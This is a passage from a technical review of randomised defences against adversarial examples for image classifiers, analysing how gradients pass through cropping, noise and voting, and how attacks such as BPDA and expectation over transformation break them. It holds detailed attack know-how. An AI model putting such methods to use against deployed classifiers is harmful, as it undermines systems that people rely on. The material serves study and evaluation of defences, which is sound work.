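|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 0.2 | 19 | 2.6 | 16 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ | 0.1 | 12 | 2.7 | 17 |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ | 19.1 | 95 | 6.3 | 41 |
| DeepFool | – | 34 | – | 20 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.1 | 18 | 29 | 85 |
| FGSM | 11 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| JSMA | 53 | 98 | 78 | 100 |

The targeted $L_2$ attack, which always fooled the point classifier, succeeded against the majority vote on only 0.2% of MNIST images and 2.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The untargeted version still succeeded on 19% and 16%, respectively, which leaves a robust accuracy of 81% and 84% on images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

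Cao and Gong attribute the gap between targeted and untargeted success to the number of attempts, since their untargeted attacks (apart from DeepFool) take the best of the nine targeted results. This cannot be the whole explanation on MNIST, because a success rate of 0.2% over 900 attempts is about two adversarial examples, which could account for at most two of the 19 images. In most of the other cases, the vote presumably returned a wrong label that the attacker had not aimed for. The untargeted columns are therefore the relevant ones for a defender who cares about correct labels.

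The table also shows that cruder attacks often do better against the vote. On MNIST, JSMA changed 72 pixels on average to fool the point classifier, while the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack changed only 19, but JSMA fooled the vote almost three times as often. On CIFAR-10, untargeted FGSM fooled the vote on all 100 images with an average change of about two grey levels per value, less than half of what the random noise could add. According to Cao and Gong, this is because less efficient attacks tend to leave the image further past the boundary. The vote mainly defeats attackers who stop as soon as the label flips. Cao and Gong also tried enlarged and high-confidence versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which go further past the boundary and succeed much more often.

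He and colleagues repeated the test with their own networks, the same values of $r$ and only 100 noisy copies per image. Against an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack that looked for the smallest change, the vote labelled 95% of 100 MNIST images and 71% of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the point classifier got none right. The vote barely helped against FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight grey levels, accuracy was 16% with the vote and 17% without it. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, it was 16% with the vote and 9% without it. The vote also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 96% to 93%. This difference of three images could be chance, though He and colleagues had also taken $r$ from Cao and Gong's network instead of searching for a value that suited their own.

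### The comparison with adversarial training

Cao and Gong concluded that their method was more robust than adversarial training and than distillation, a defence that retrains the network on the probabilities an earlier network produced. The Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded 100% of the time against both of these defences. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change can keep enlarging the change until the label flips, so it will reach 100% against almost any network whose gradients it can use. The size of the change needed is a better measure of robustness. The attacker could also use the retrained networks' own gradients, but could attack the vote only through the point classifier. Access was uneven in much the same way in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

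Cao and Gong used an older, weaker form of adversarial training. They trained on DeepFool examples, following the original approach of Goodfellow and colleagues. They did not use Mądry and colleagues' training on PGD examples because it reduces accuracy too much on unmodified images. Their version gave little protection against the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, whose average $L_2$ change rose from 0.192 to 0.215 on CIFAR-10 and fell on MNIST.

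He et al. show how much stronger the baseline could have been. On CIFAR-10, the attack that minimises distortion needed an average RMS distortion of 0.82 grey levels to fool their ordinary network and 3.83 to fool one trained on PGD examples. PGD training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 96% to 86%, so Cao and Gong's objection was fair. Region-based classification avoids that loss of accuracy, but their experiments don't establish that it protects as well.

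### ImageNet and the cost of a prediction

Cao and Gong ran no experiments on ImageNet, so they give no value of $r$ for it, and their results do not show whether a vote among 1,000 classes would keep the network's accuracy on unmodified images. When He and colleagues tried the defence on a small set of ImageNet images, they reused the CIFAR-10 value, $r = 0.02$.

The number of network runs is a practical obstacle on ImageNet. Cao and Gong's vote runs the network 1,000 times per picture, compared with 30 for cropping-rescaling. Labelling ImageNet's 50,000 validation images once would take 50 million runs, and a search for $r$ on a set of that size would take 50 million for each value tried. Sharad and colleagues describe the method with 10,000 copies per prediction, the number from the original measurement on digits, which would require ten times as many runs. In their comparison of randomised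 defences, they used only 200 untouched ImageNet pictures because of the computation required.

A defender can classify the copies in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation. Drawing fewer copies reduces both. If votes on ImageNet are as lopsided as Tabacof and Valle's trials suggest, the 100 copies that He and colleagues used would be enough for most pictures. The defender could draw extra copies only for pictures where the vote among the first 100 is close.

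## Which steps pass a gradient to the attacker

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture before any cropping or noise. Backpropagation computes this gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all the steps between the picture and the loss, so a single step with a derivative of zero makes the gradient zero. The table breaks both defences into these steps.

| Step | Random? | Differentiable? | What the attacker can use |
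|---|---|---|---|
| **Cropping-rescaling** | | | |
| Choose the crop's position | Yes | Position does not depend on the pixels | Positions the attacker draws |
| Cut out the square | No | Yes | Exact derivative |
| Enlarge it | No | Yes | Exact derivative |
| Round to whole grey levels (optional) | No | Zero almost everywhere | Identity: ignore the rounding |
| Run the network | No | Yes | Exact derivative |
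| Average the predictions | No | Yes | Exact derivative |
| Pick the top class | No | Zero almost everywhere | Loss on the averaged prediction |
| **Region-based classification** | | | |
| Draw the noise | Yes | Noise does not depend on the pixels, except near 0 and 1 | Noise the attacker draws |
| Add it, keeping values between 0 and 1 | No | Almost everywhere | Exact derivative |
| Run the network | No | Yes | Exact derivative |
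| Label each copy | No | Zero almost everywhere | The copy's logits |
| Count the votes and pick the winner | No | Zero almost everywhere | Loss on the averaged logits |

The two defences differ mainly in the order of their last steps. Cropping-rescaling averages the classifier's outputs over the crops and then picks a label once, as an ordinary classifier does, so an attacker can compute a gradient through the average. Region-based classification picks a label for each copy before combining the results, which discards the gradient.

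### Cropping and enlarging as matrices

Write one colour channel of the picture as a column $x$ of 50,176 pixel values. Cutting out a 90 by 90 square keeps 8,100 of them. This amounts to multiplying $x$ by a selection matrix $S$ with 8,100 rows, each of which contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Bilinear enlargement makes every pixel of the result a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels in the crop, so it too is multiplication by a fixed matrix, $R$. The network's input is $u = RSx$, and the chain rule gives

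$$\nabla_x \ell = S^{\top} R^{\top}\, \nabla_u \ell$$

For example, suppose the picture is a single row of five pixels and the crop keeps the third and fourth, with values $a$ and $b$. Enlarging the crop to four pixels gives $a$, $\tfrac23 a+\tfrac13 b$, $\tfrac13 a+\tfrac23 b$ and $b$. Suppose also that backpropagation gives the slopes $(1, 2, -1, 3)$ at the network's input. For each of $a$ and $b$, $R^{\top}$ multiplies the four slopes by that value's weights in the enlarged pixels and adds the results, which gives 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. $S^{\top}$ then puts these numbers in the third and fourth positions and zeros elsewhere, giving $(0, 0, 2, 3, 0)$.

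Some of the gradient is lost. Slopes of $(1, -2, 1, 0)$ at the network's input would give zero for both $a$ and $b$, because no choice of these two values can produce such a fine pattern across four pixels. In the real defence, 8,100 values per channel determine all 50,176 inputs. This really does limit the attacker, because no change to the crop could create the missing patterns.

The crop's random position causes no such loss, because the defender draws it without regard to the pixel values and the attacker can treat it as a constant when differentiating. Treating the position as a constant would be less accurate for crops that depend on the picture's content, such as those Luo and colleagues placed where a program predicted people would look. A small change to the pixels could move such a crop, and $S^{\top}R^{\top}$ omits this effect.

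Only rounding blocks the gradient. If the defender's software stores the enlarged crop as whole numbers from 0 to 255, a tiny change to $x$ usually leaves the stored numbers unchanged, so the exact derivative is zero. But rounding moves a value by at most half a grey level, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale, so an attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient.

The released code of Guo and colleagues crops images while loading them, before they reach the network, so an off-the-shelf attack on the network leaves the crops out. To include them, the attacker has to add cropping and enlargement to the computation that the software differentiates.

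### Where in the picture a change has an effect

The zeros in $S^{\top}$ mean that a change matters only in the crops that contain it. With the pixels along a side numbered from 1 to 224, the number of the 135 starting positions that include pixel $i$ is

$$c(i) = \min(i,\; 90,\; 225-i)$$

If the defender draws crop positions uniformly, the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ lies in a given crop with probability $c(i)\,c(j)/135^2$. This probability is 44% throughout a central block of 46 by 46 pixels and falls to about 0.5% at the middle of an edge. With 30 crops, a corner pixel influences about one prediction in 600. The outermost 22 pixels on every side make up 35% of the picture but only 8% of an average crop, while the central quarter of the picture makes up 54% of the crop.

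Pixels near the centre of the picture lie in more crops than pixels near the edge. How much this matters to an attacker depends on how the size of the change is limited. Under a limit on the maximum change per pixel value, altering the edges doesn't reduce how much the attacker can alter the centre. Under a limit on the Euclidean length, which is in effect what Guo and colleagues used, it does. A change spread evenly over the picture puts 16% of its squared length into an average crop, while a change of the same length confined to the central block puts 44% there. Confining the whole change to the centre may not be best, since it is more visible and the network may respond more strongly to other parts of the crop. The attacker does not have to work out the best balance by hand, because a gradient averaged over many crops already gives more weight to pixels that lie in more of them.

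### Noise, labels and votes

Adding noise in region-based classification preserves the gradient, since the derivative of $x_j + \eta_j$ with respect to $x_j$ is 1 for any fixed noise $\eta_j$. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 changes this slightly. In the version that Sharad and colleagues tested, the defender clips values outside this range, and a clipped value has a derivative of 0. For a black pixel, this happens in about half of the copies, so the average derivative is one half. Under Cao and Gong's definition, the defender instead draws the noisy value of a black pixel uniformly between 0 and $r$, as $u\,(x_j + r)$ with $u$ random between 0 and 1. The derivative is then $u$, which also averages one half.

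The gradient disappears when the defender labels the copies. Write $a_i(x)$ for the number of votes for class $i$ among $m$ copies:

$$a_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j Z(x+\eta_k)_j = i\big]$$

If no copy of $x$ lies exactly on a boundary between labels, a small enough change to $x$ leaves every label, and therefore every count, the same.

Suppose that the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat" is 0.2, 1.5, 0.4, −0.8 and −1.1 on five noisy copies. "Dog" wins by three votes to two. If the attacker finds a change that lowers every difference by 0.1, the vote stays the same, but the average difference drops from 0.04 to −0.06. Another change in the same direction, lowering every difference by a further 0.2, flips the first copy and with it the vote. The attacker can therefore use the average to choose a direction, but not as a reliable sign of success, because it was already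 negative while "dog" was still winning.

The zero gradient comes from counting samples. The exact rule, which compares volumes, does have a gradient. Let $p_i(x)$ be the share of the hypercube that the network labels $i$. When $x_j$ increases, the hypercube gains a thin slice on one side and loses one on the other, so away from the limits at 0 and 1

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{q_i^{+} - q_i^{-}}{2r}$$

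where $q_i^{+}$ and $q_i^{-}$ are the shares of label $i$ on the two opposite faces. An attacker could estimate these shares by sampling, but even one sample per face takes 301,056 network runs for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Averaging logits is far cheaper, since one backward pass through each noisy copy gives the slopes for all the pixel values at once.

Attacks on later classifiers that vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise added have used similar substitutes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes a direct attack on the vote as "somewhat ill-behaved" because of the hard labels. Its attack instead lowers the average probability of the correct class, and the resulting images also fool the vote. Cohen and colleagues summed the gradients of the ordinary training loss over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps.

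The gradient through the probabilities can vanish when the network is very confident. The derivative of a class's probability $F$ with respect to its own logit is $F(1-F)$. If "dog" leads by 20 logits, $1-F$ is about two billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds $F$ to exactly 1 and the derivative to 0. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which averages the probabilities of several networks as a defence, includes attacks on the logits for this reason. But when the attacker averages logits, a copy already classified as "cat" still affects the average as much as before, so the attacker may waste effort raising its "cat" score further.

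### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

When a model lacks useful gradients for an attack, researchers speak of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable.
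- Stochastic gradients depend on the defender's random draws, so a gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the product of derivatives shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Cropping-rescaling has only stochastic gradients. Two random crops share 27% of their area on average, and about one pair in five does not overlap at all, so a gradient from one crop is zero over much of the next. Athalye and colleagues discuss the defence under gradient shattering only because they treat all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations together. Region-based classification has stochastic gradients because of the noise and shattered gradients because of the vote. Neither defence involves the long chains of computation that arise when, for instance, a defender runs an optimisation on each picture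 before classifying it. An attacker can often get around such chains by searching over different variables, for which the gradient behaves better.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to work around the obfuscation broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

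They also list five warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

For example, thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so the paper's white-box attack must have been weak.

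An attacker who backpropagated through the vote in region-based classification would see the third and fifth signs immediately, because a zero gradient is useless at any perturbation budget. Cao and Gong found that one-step FGSM fooled the vote more often than the iterated version, probably because the iterated attack overshot the boundary by less. This result seems to match the first sign, but the iterated attack had not got stuck, since both attacks used the point classifier's gradients, which work well.

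Recent papers still find masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. One, based on a model called Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its true gradients, computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. For a second model, which reconstructs more realistic pictures, true gradients gave the strongest attack or nearly so, which suggests that its robustness was not just masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in image classifiers to the rounding problem described above, because the trained networks often gave one class all of the probability. A modified loss avoided the problem. The networks had not been designed to resist attack, so a zero gradient is not evidence of a defence.

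### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The simplest case of a shattered gradient is bit-depth reduction, Guo and colleagues' rounding of each pixel value to one of eight levels:

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(7x)}{7}$$

The function $g$ maps an input of 0.45 to 3/7, or about 0.43. The output stays at 3/7 until the attacker raises the input past 0.5, then jumps to 4/7. Since $g$ is flat except at seven such jumps, backpropagation returns a gradient of zero.

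To attack it with BPDA, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Round the current picture exactly as the defender would, and run the network on the result.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the network's input, which gives the gradient at the rounded picture $g(x)$.
3. Treat the derivative of the rounding as 1, and so apply that gradient unchanged to the unrounded picture $x$.
4. Move $x$ a small step, project it back inside the budget and start again.

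In symbols, with $f$ for the network and its loss together,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

This works because the rounding function is a staircase from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. Suppose the budget is eight grey levels, or about 0.031 per value. If pixel values are spread evenly, raising them all by that much pushes about 22% of them over a threshold, and each of those jumps by 1/7, or about 0.143. The average change after rounding is $0.22 \times 0.143 \approx 0.031$, the same as without rounding. The approximation is wrong for almost every individual pixel but about right on average, and an attack on 150,528 values depends mostly on the average. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly off.

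The attacker replaces the rounding step only on the backward pass. Replacing it on the forward pass too would mean attacking the undefended network, as a gray-box attacker does. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a step on both passes, rather than only on the backward pass, made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

The stand-in does not have to be the identity. For thermometer encoding, the BPDA attack replaced each threshold with a ramp that is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. Without adversarial training, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, with changes of up to 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 0%. The attack on region-based classification likewise counts the real votes on the forward pass to check for success, and uses averaged logits on the backward pass.

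Backpropagating through a poor approximation of a transformation can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied BaRT, a defence that applies many random transformations in a row. BaRT's designers had attacked it by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagating through the imitations. This attack was weaker than one that treated every transformation as the identity, and using exact gradients wherever they existed was stronger still. The imitation network is a poor approximation of cropping because each of its output pixels depends only on input pixels up to 11 places away, whereas a 90-pixel crop from a 224-pixel picture can shift a pixel by as many as 134 places. The identity is also a poor approximation of cropping, as it assigns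 gradients to the wrong pixels. An attacker has no reason to use either, since $S^{\top}R^{\top}$ is exact and takes little compute.

### The case for random, non-differentiable defences

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation defence should be "non-differentiable and randomized". For example, they expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. Region-based classification is the better design by this standard, because cropping-rescaling is random but differentiable.

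Non-differentiability is the weaker half of the argument. It blocks the direct gradient calculation without removing any adversarial examples, and an attacker can recover a useful gradient by substituting a reasonable differentiable approximation. Athalye and colleagues got past even total variance minimisation and quilting by combining BPDA with EOT.

The gray-box experiments could not show which steps pass a gradient to the attacker, because the attacker in them never computes a gradient through the transformation. In the first two experiments by Guo and colleagues, quilting was deterministic because it always used the nearest matching patch. With a network retrained on quilted images, it still stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks computed on the original network. This counts against their suggestion, based on the gray-box results, that randomness is "particularly crucial".

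A better argument for randomness is that the attacker needs a change that works on most of the images the defender might draw, which is harder than fooling the network on one image, even with perfect gradients. But the attacker still has a fixed target. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the expected prediction over all random draws is itself a deterministic classifier. For cropping-rescaling, computing it exactly would take 18,225 network runs, one for each possible crop, or about 18 times as many as Cao and Gong used for a single vote.

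Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much the randomness in earlier defences hindered attackers in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). Against one of Guo and colleagues' defences, an attack with a single random draw per step succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 100% for the published attack with 30 draws per step. Taking many small steps had much the same effect as averaging over several draws at each step. Tramèr and colleagues likewise concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way.

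Some defences are so random that a gradient computed under a single draw is nearly useless to the attacker. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined defences that clean a picture with a randomised image generator, and found an average correlation of only 0.08 between adversarial changes computed under different random draws. Even an attacker who averages gradients over many draws still has to fool a new draw at test time. A defence that averages 30 crops or counts 1,000 votes loses much of this protection, because its prediction becomes steadier for the attacker as well as for the defender.

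## Attacking the average over random crops

To defeat cropping-rescaling, an attacker needs a change that fools the network on most of the crops the defender might draw. Makers of adversarial objects had already faced this problem, because a camera may see an object from any angle and an ordinary adversarial example tends to stop working when the view changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by optimising over a distribution of transformations, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

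### The objective and its gradient

Let $t$ be one random transformation, here cutting out a square and enlarging it, and let $T$ be the distribution from which the defender draws it. For a wanted label $y^*$ and a budget $\rho$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell(t(x+\delta),\,y^*)\big]$$

An untargeted attacker maximises the same expression with the true label in place of $y^*$. Either attacker needs the gradient of the expectation, which equals the expectation of the gradient:

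$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell(t(x+\delta),y^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_\delta\, \ell(t(x+\delta),y^*)\big]$$

Cropping picks one of 18,225 possible squares with equal probability, so the expected loss is the average of 18,225 losses. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, the gradient of this average is the average of the individual gradients. The attacker can estimate it from a random sample of squares.

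The gradient of an average can differ from the average of the gradients if the quantity being averaged jumps. Suppose a picture consists of one value $x$ between −1 and 1, the defender adds noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the label is "dog" whenever the sum is positive. The probability of "dog" is $(1+x)/2$, which has a slope of one half. But for any single draw of the noise, the label is a step function of $x$, whose slope is zero except at the jump, so the average slope is also zero. Cropping-rescaling avoids this because it averages scores instead of labels.

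The attacker can also differentiate the loss of the averaged prediction, which is closer to what the defender computes. If the defender averages probabilities, and $p_k$ is the probability of the wanted label on crop $k$, then

$$\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} p_k\Big)=\sum_{k} \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_k)$$

If an attack averages the target label's probability over crops before computing the loss, the crops on which that label is already likely dominate the gradient. Averaging the losses instead gives every crop the same weight, which seems better suited to a perturbation that has to work on all of them.

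The full attack repeats five steps:

1. Draw $m$ new random squares.
2. Cut them out of the current altered picture, enlarge them and compute the loss on each.
3. Backpropagate each loss to the whole picture and average the $m$ gradients.
4. Move the picture a small step against the average gradient (or along it, for an untargeted attack).
5. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back.

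If the change $\delta$ is longer than the Euclidean limit $\rho$, the attacker projects it by multiplying the whole change by $\rho/\|\delta\|_2$. An RMS distortion of 0.005 on a 224 by 224 picture corresponds to a length of 1.94, so the attacker multiplies a change of length 2.5 by 0.78. In their 2018 tests of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues handled Euclidean budgets with the Carlini-Wagner penalty instead of projecting.

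### How many crops per step

If the slope for pixel value $j$ varies from crop to crop with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, its average over $m$ independent crops has standard deviation $\sigma_j/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many crops.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 over random crops, with a standard deviation of 4. If the noise is roughly normal, the gradient from a single crop has the right sign about 60% of the time. Averaging over 10 crops raises this to 79%, over 30 to 91% and over 100 to 99%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few dozen crops, which are usually enough.

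The noise in the average gradient varies across the image, because a crop that misses a pixel gives it a gradient of zero. If we assume for simplicity that a pixel's gradient is the same in every crop that contains it, random sampling of 30 crops from a 224-pixel image causes an error of about 20% in the average gradient of a central pixel and about 260% for a pixel at the middle of an edge. In 86% of steps, no crop contains that edge pixel. The extra noise at the edges hardly hurts the attacker, since pixels that seldom appear in the attacker's crops seldom appear in the defender's either.

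### The result on ImageNet

Athalye and colleagues tested the defences of Guo and colleagues on an Inception v3 network, using 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random wrong label as the target. They describe the attack on cropping-rescaling as "a direct application of EOT". For the strongest of the defences, accuracy fell to 0% and the attack produced the target label every time, at a normalised $L_2$ dissimilarity of 0.01. In the gray-box tests by Guo and colleagues, cropping-rescaling had kept 41% to 50% accuracy under changes six times as large.

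Athalye and colleagues don't name the strongest defence or give a separate figure for cropping. The best evidence on cropping alone comes from Gao and colleagues, who reran the released attack code and report 0% accuracy for cropping after 1,000 steps with 30 crops per step. By their account, the defender cuts 90-pixel squares out of a 299-pixel picture, so each square covers 9% of the picture instead of 16%, and takes a majority vote over the squares instead of averaging. Smaller squares overlap less, which should make a targeted attack harder.

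The size of the change is less certain than the 0%. Athalye and colleagues give an RMS distortion of 0.05 in their text, which is nearly 13 grey levels, but 0.005 in their summary table, which is little more than one. The version published at ICML still has this mismatch. The table is very probably right, because a distortion of 0.05 is incompatible with a dissimilarity of 0.01. Some doubt remains because Gao and colleagues, who worked from the code, also write 0.05, though they may have copied it from the text.

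### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence similar to cropping-rescaling. The defender resizes a 299 by 299 picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, fills the rest with zeros and runs the network once. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence crops nothing and enlarges the picture by at most 10%, so it reduces accuracy only slightly. With the random steps added, Inception v3 still correctly labelled 97.3% of the images it had labelled correctly without them.

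Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. Their strongest test used 21 fixed patterns instead, made from five sizes and up to five positions for each. They attacked 500 images on those 21 patterns and then measured accuracy, in per cent, with the defender drawing patterns afresh. For Inception v3 they found:

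| Attack on the 21 patterns | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy on fresh patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 grey levels | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, 5 grey levels | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, 10 grey levels | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0.6 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6 | 62.9 |

Athalye and colleagues took the lowest accuracy on fresh patterns, 32.8%, as the figure to beat, and attributed it to the attack overfitting to its fixed set. Overfitting explains other results, but not that one. FGSM worked almost as well on fresh patterns as on those it was aimed at, but its single step was too crude to fool the network even on the latter. The Carlini-Wagner attack did overfit, fooling the network on nearly all of the 21 patterns but on only 37% of fresh ones. Part of that gap may arise because the attack stops so close to the decision boundary.

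A rough model shows why a fixed set overfits. Suppose the network responds linearly to small changes, and that each pattern has its own gradient, the direction in pixel space that most raises the wanted label's lead. Let all these gradients have the same length, and let any two have correlation $c$. The smallest change that raises the lead equally on $m$ fixed patterns is a multiple of the sum of their gradients. On a new pattern, the same change achieves only a fraction of that effect:

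$$\frac{mc}{mc+1-c}$$

If $c = 0.05$, an attack on one pattern keeps 5% of its effect on a new one, an attack on 21 patterns keeps 53%, and an attack on 1,000 keeps 98%. An attacker who stops as soon as the classification flips under all 21 patterns therefore has only about half the effect needed on the pattern the defender will draw. A 299 by 299 colour picture has 268,203 pixel values, so the optimiser has ample freedom to flip each of the 21 patterns with details that affect only that pattern.

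EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the attack of Athalye and colleagues takes 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Over these 30,000 draws, each of the 12,528 patterns comes up more than twice on average. Using every pattern at every step would have taken 12.5 million gradient computations. Xie and colleagues were right that this is a lot of work, but the attacker does not have to do it. Athalye and colleagues also object to the argument in principle, because making an attack ten times slower does not make a defence more robust.

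Their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the chosen label for every image. The maximum change was 0.031, or eight grey levels, compared with the ten that FGSM had used. They counted the attack on an image as successful only if the network mislabelled it on all ten random draws. An image that fooled the network on nine patterns in ten would pass this test only 35% of the time, so the attack images must have worked on practically every pattern.

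The 0.0% applies to an ordinary Inception v3. Xie and colleagues' best version placed the random steps in front of a network with ensemble adversarial training and kept 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack on 21 patterns. Athalye and colleagues report no EOT result for that combination.

The linear model also suggests that randomness forces the attacker to make larger changes. A change that works on all patterns has to be $1/\sqrt{c}$ times as long as one that works on a single known pattern, or about 4.5 times as long if $c = 0.05$. This would add little protection, because very small changes can fool ordinary networks. The Carlini-Wagner changes that fooled the undefended ResNet-50 in the tests of Guo and colleagues had a dissimilarity of only about 0.002, and 4.5 times that is still below 0.01. The value of $c$ here is only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the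 correlation for these defences.

### One random draw per step

Averaging over many draws is mostly unnecessary. Gao and colleagues took five published defences that earlier work had broken with averaged gradients, and attacked them with the gradient from a single draw at each step. Against cropping-rescaling, the attack had a 99.0% success rate over 1,000 steps, each using one square crop that covered 9% of the picture. Against random resizing and padding, it reached 100% with 200 steps of one draw each, while the published attack had used 30,000 draws. Its success rate on the other three defences was between 96.1% and 100%. Gao and colleagues describe these attacks as untargeted, which means the attacker had to cause any wrong label, an easier goal than causing a chosen one.

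They also tested a defence of their own, which rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The attacks used 50 gradient computations and changes of up to eight grey levels. Ten steps with five random rotations each and fifty steps with one rotation each both succeeded on 100% of 1,000 ImageNet images when any wrong label would do, and on 99.0% when the attacker chose the label.

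An attack can instead average over the crops by taking many small steps. Over 100 sign steps, the pixel value whose sign is right only 60% of the time moves about 60 times the right way and 40 times the wrong way, for a net gain of 20 steps, give or take 10. About 98% of such pixel values end up having moved in the right direction. With large steps, the same pixel value would bounce between the limits of the budget. Gao and colleagues accordingly cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 for the crops. Elsewhere, they found that averaged gradients worked best with larger steps and single gradients with smaller ones.

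Averaging over random draws helps the attacker when the defence is random enough. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that vote over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, at a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 127 grey levels. With 1,000 gradient computations in total, 100 steps of ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. Even much weaker noise would ruin an ordinary network's accuracy, so the defender has to train the network on noisy images first.

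### Robustness that comes from errors

Training a network to handle the defence's randomness restores accuracy, but Gao and colleagues argue that it also removes most of the protection. If a network gives the same answer whichever square the defender crops, choosing the square at random neither lowers accuracy nor hinders the attacker.

They prove a version of this for a very small example. Each "picture" is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The attacker can move any number by 1. The defender adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then either leaves the classifier alone or moves its boundary from 0 to 1 to match the shifted data. The defender can also take a majority vote over many draws of the noise.

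Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly labelled inputs that stay correct under attack. Their formulas also give the share of all inputs that are correct under attack, which is the more usual measure of robust accuracy. In per cent:

| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct inputs that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
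| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76.0 | 50.0 | 65.8 |
| Noise, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

By their measure, the noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%. (One passage in their appendix gives 67.7% for this case, but their formula yields 70.4%.) But 50% of inputs survive the attack in every row. The noise makes the classifier fail on some fragile inputs before any attack, so fewer remain for the attacker to break. The apparent gain disappears as the defender recovers accuracy, and the majority vote returns the classifier to its original accuracy and robustness.

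The exact tie at 50% occurs only at this budget, and a one-number input is much simpler than a photograph. Experiments on real networks show a similar but less stark pattern. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and aimed a targeted attack at the defended network. Before the network had trained on noisy pictures, the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but accuracy on unattacked pictures was 14.7%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. After training, accuracy rose to 77.9% and the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time. The attack's initial failure was therefore mostly due to the network's inability to classify noisy pictures. Still, 29.5% is far below the near-total success of attacks on the crops, so training on noise does seem to provide some resistance that a random input step alone does not.

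Cropping-rescaling is at the unfavourable end of this trade-off because standard training on random crops already makes the network produce similar outputs for different crops of an image.

### Attackers who try again

Fresh randomness also gives the attacker fresh chances. Suppose an altered picture fools the defended classifier with a probability of 10% each time the attacker submits it. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is

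$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

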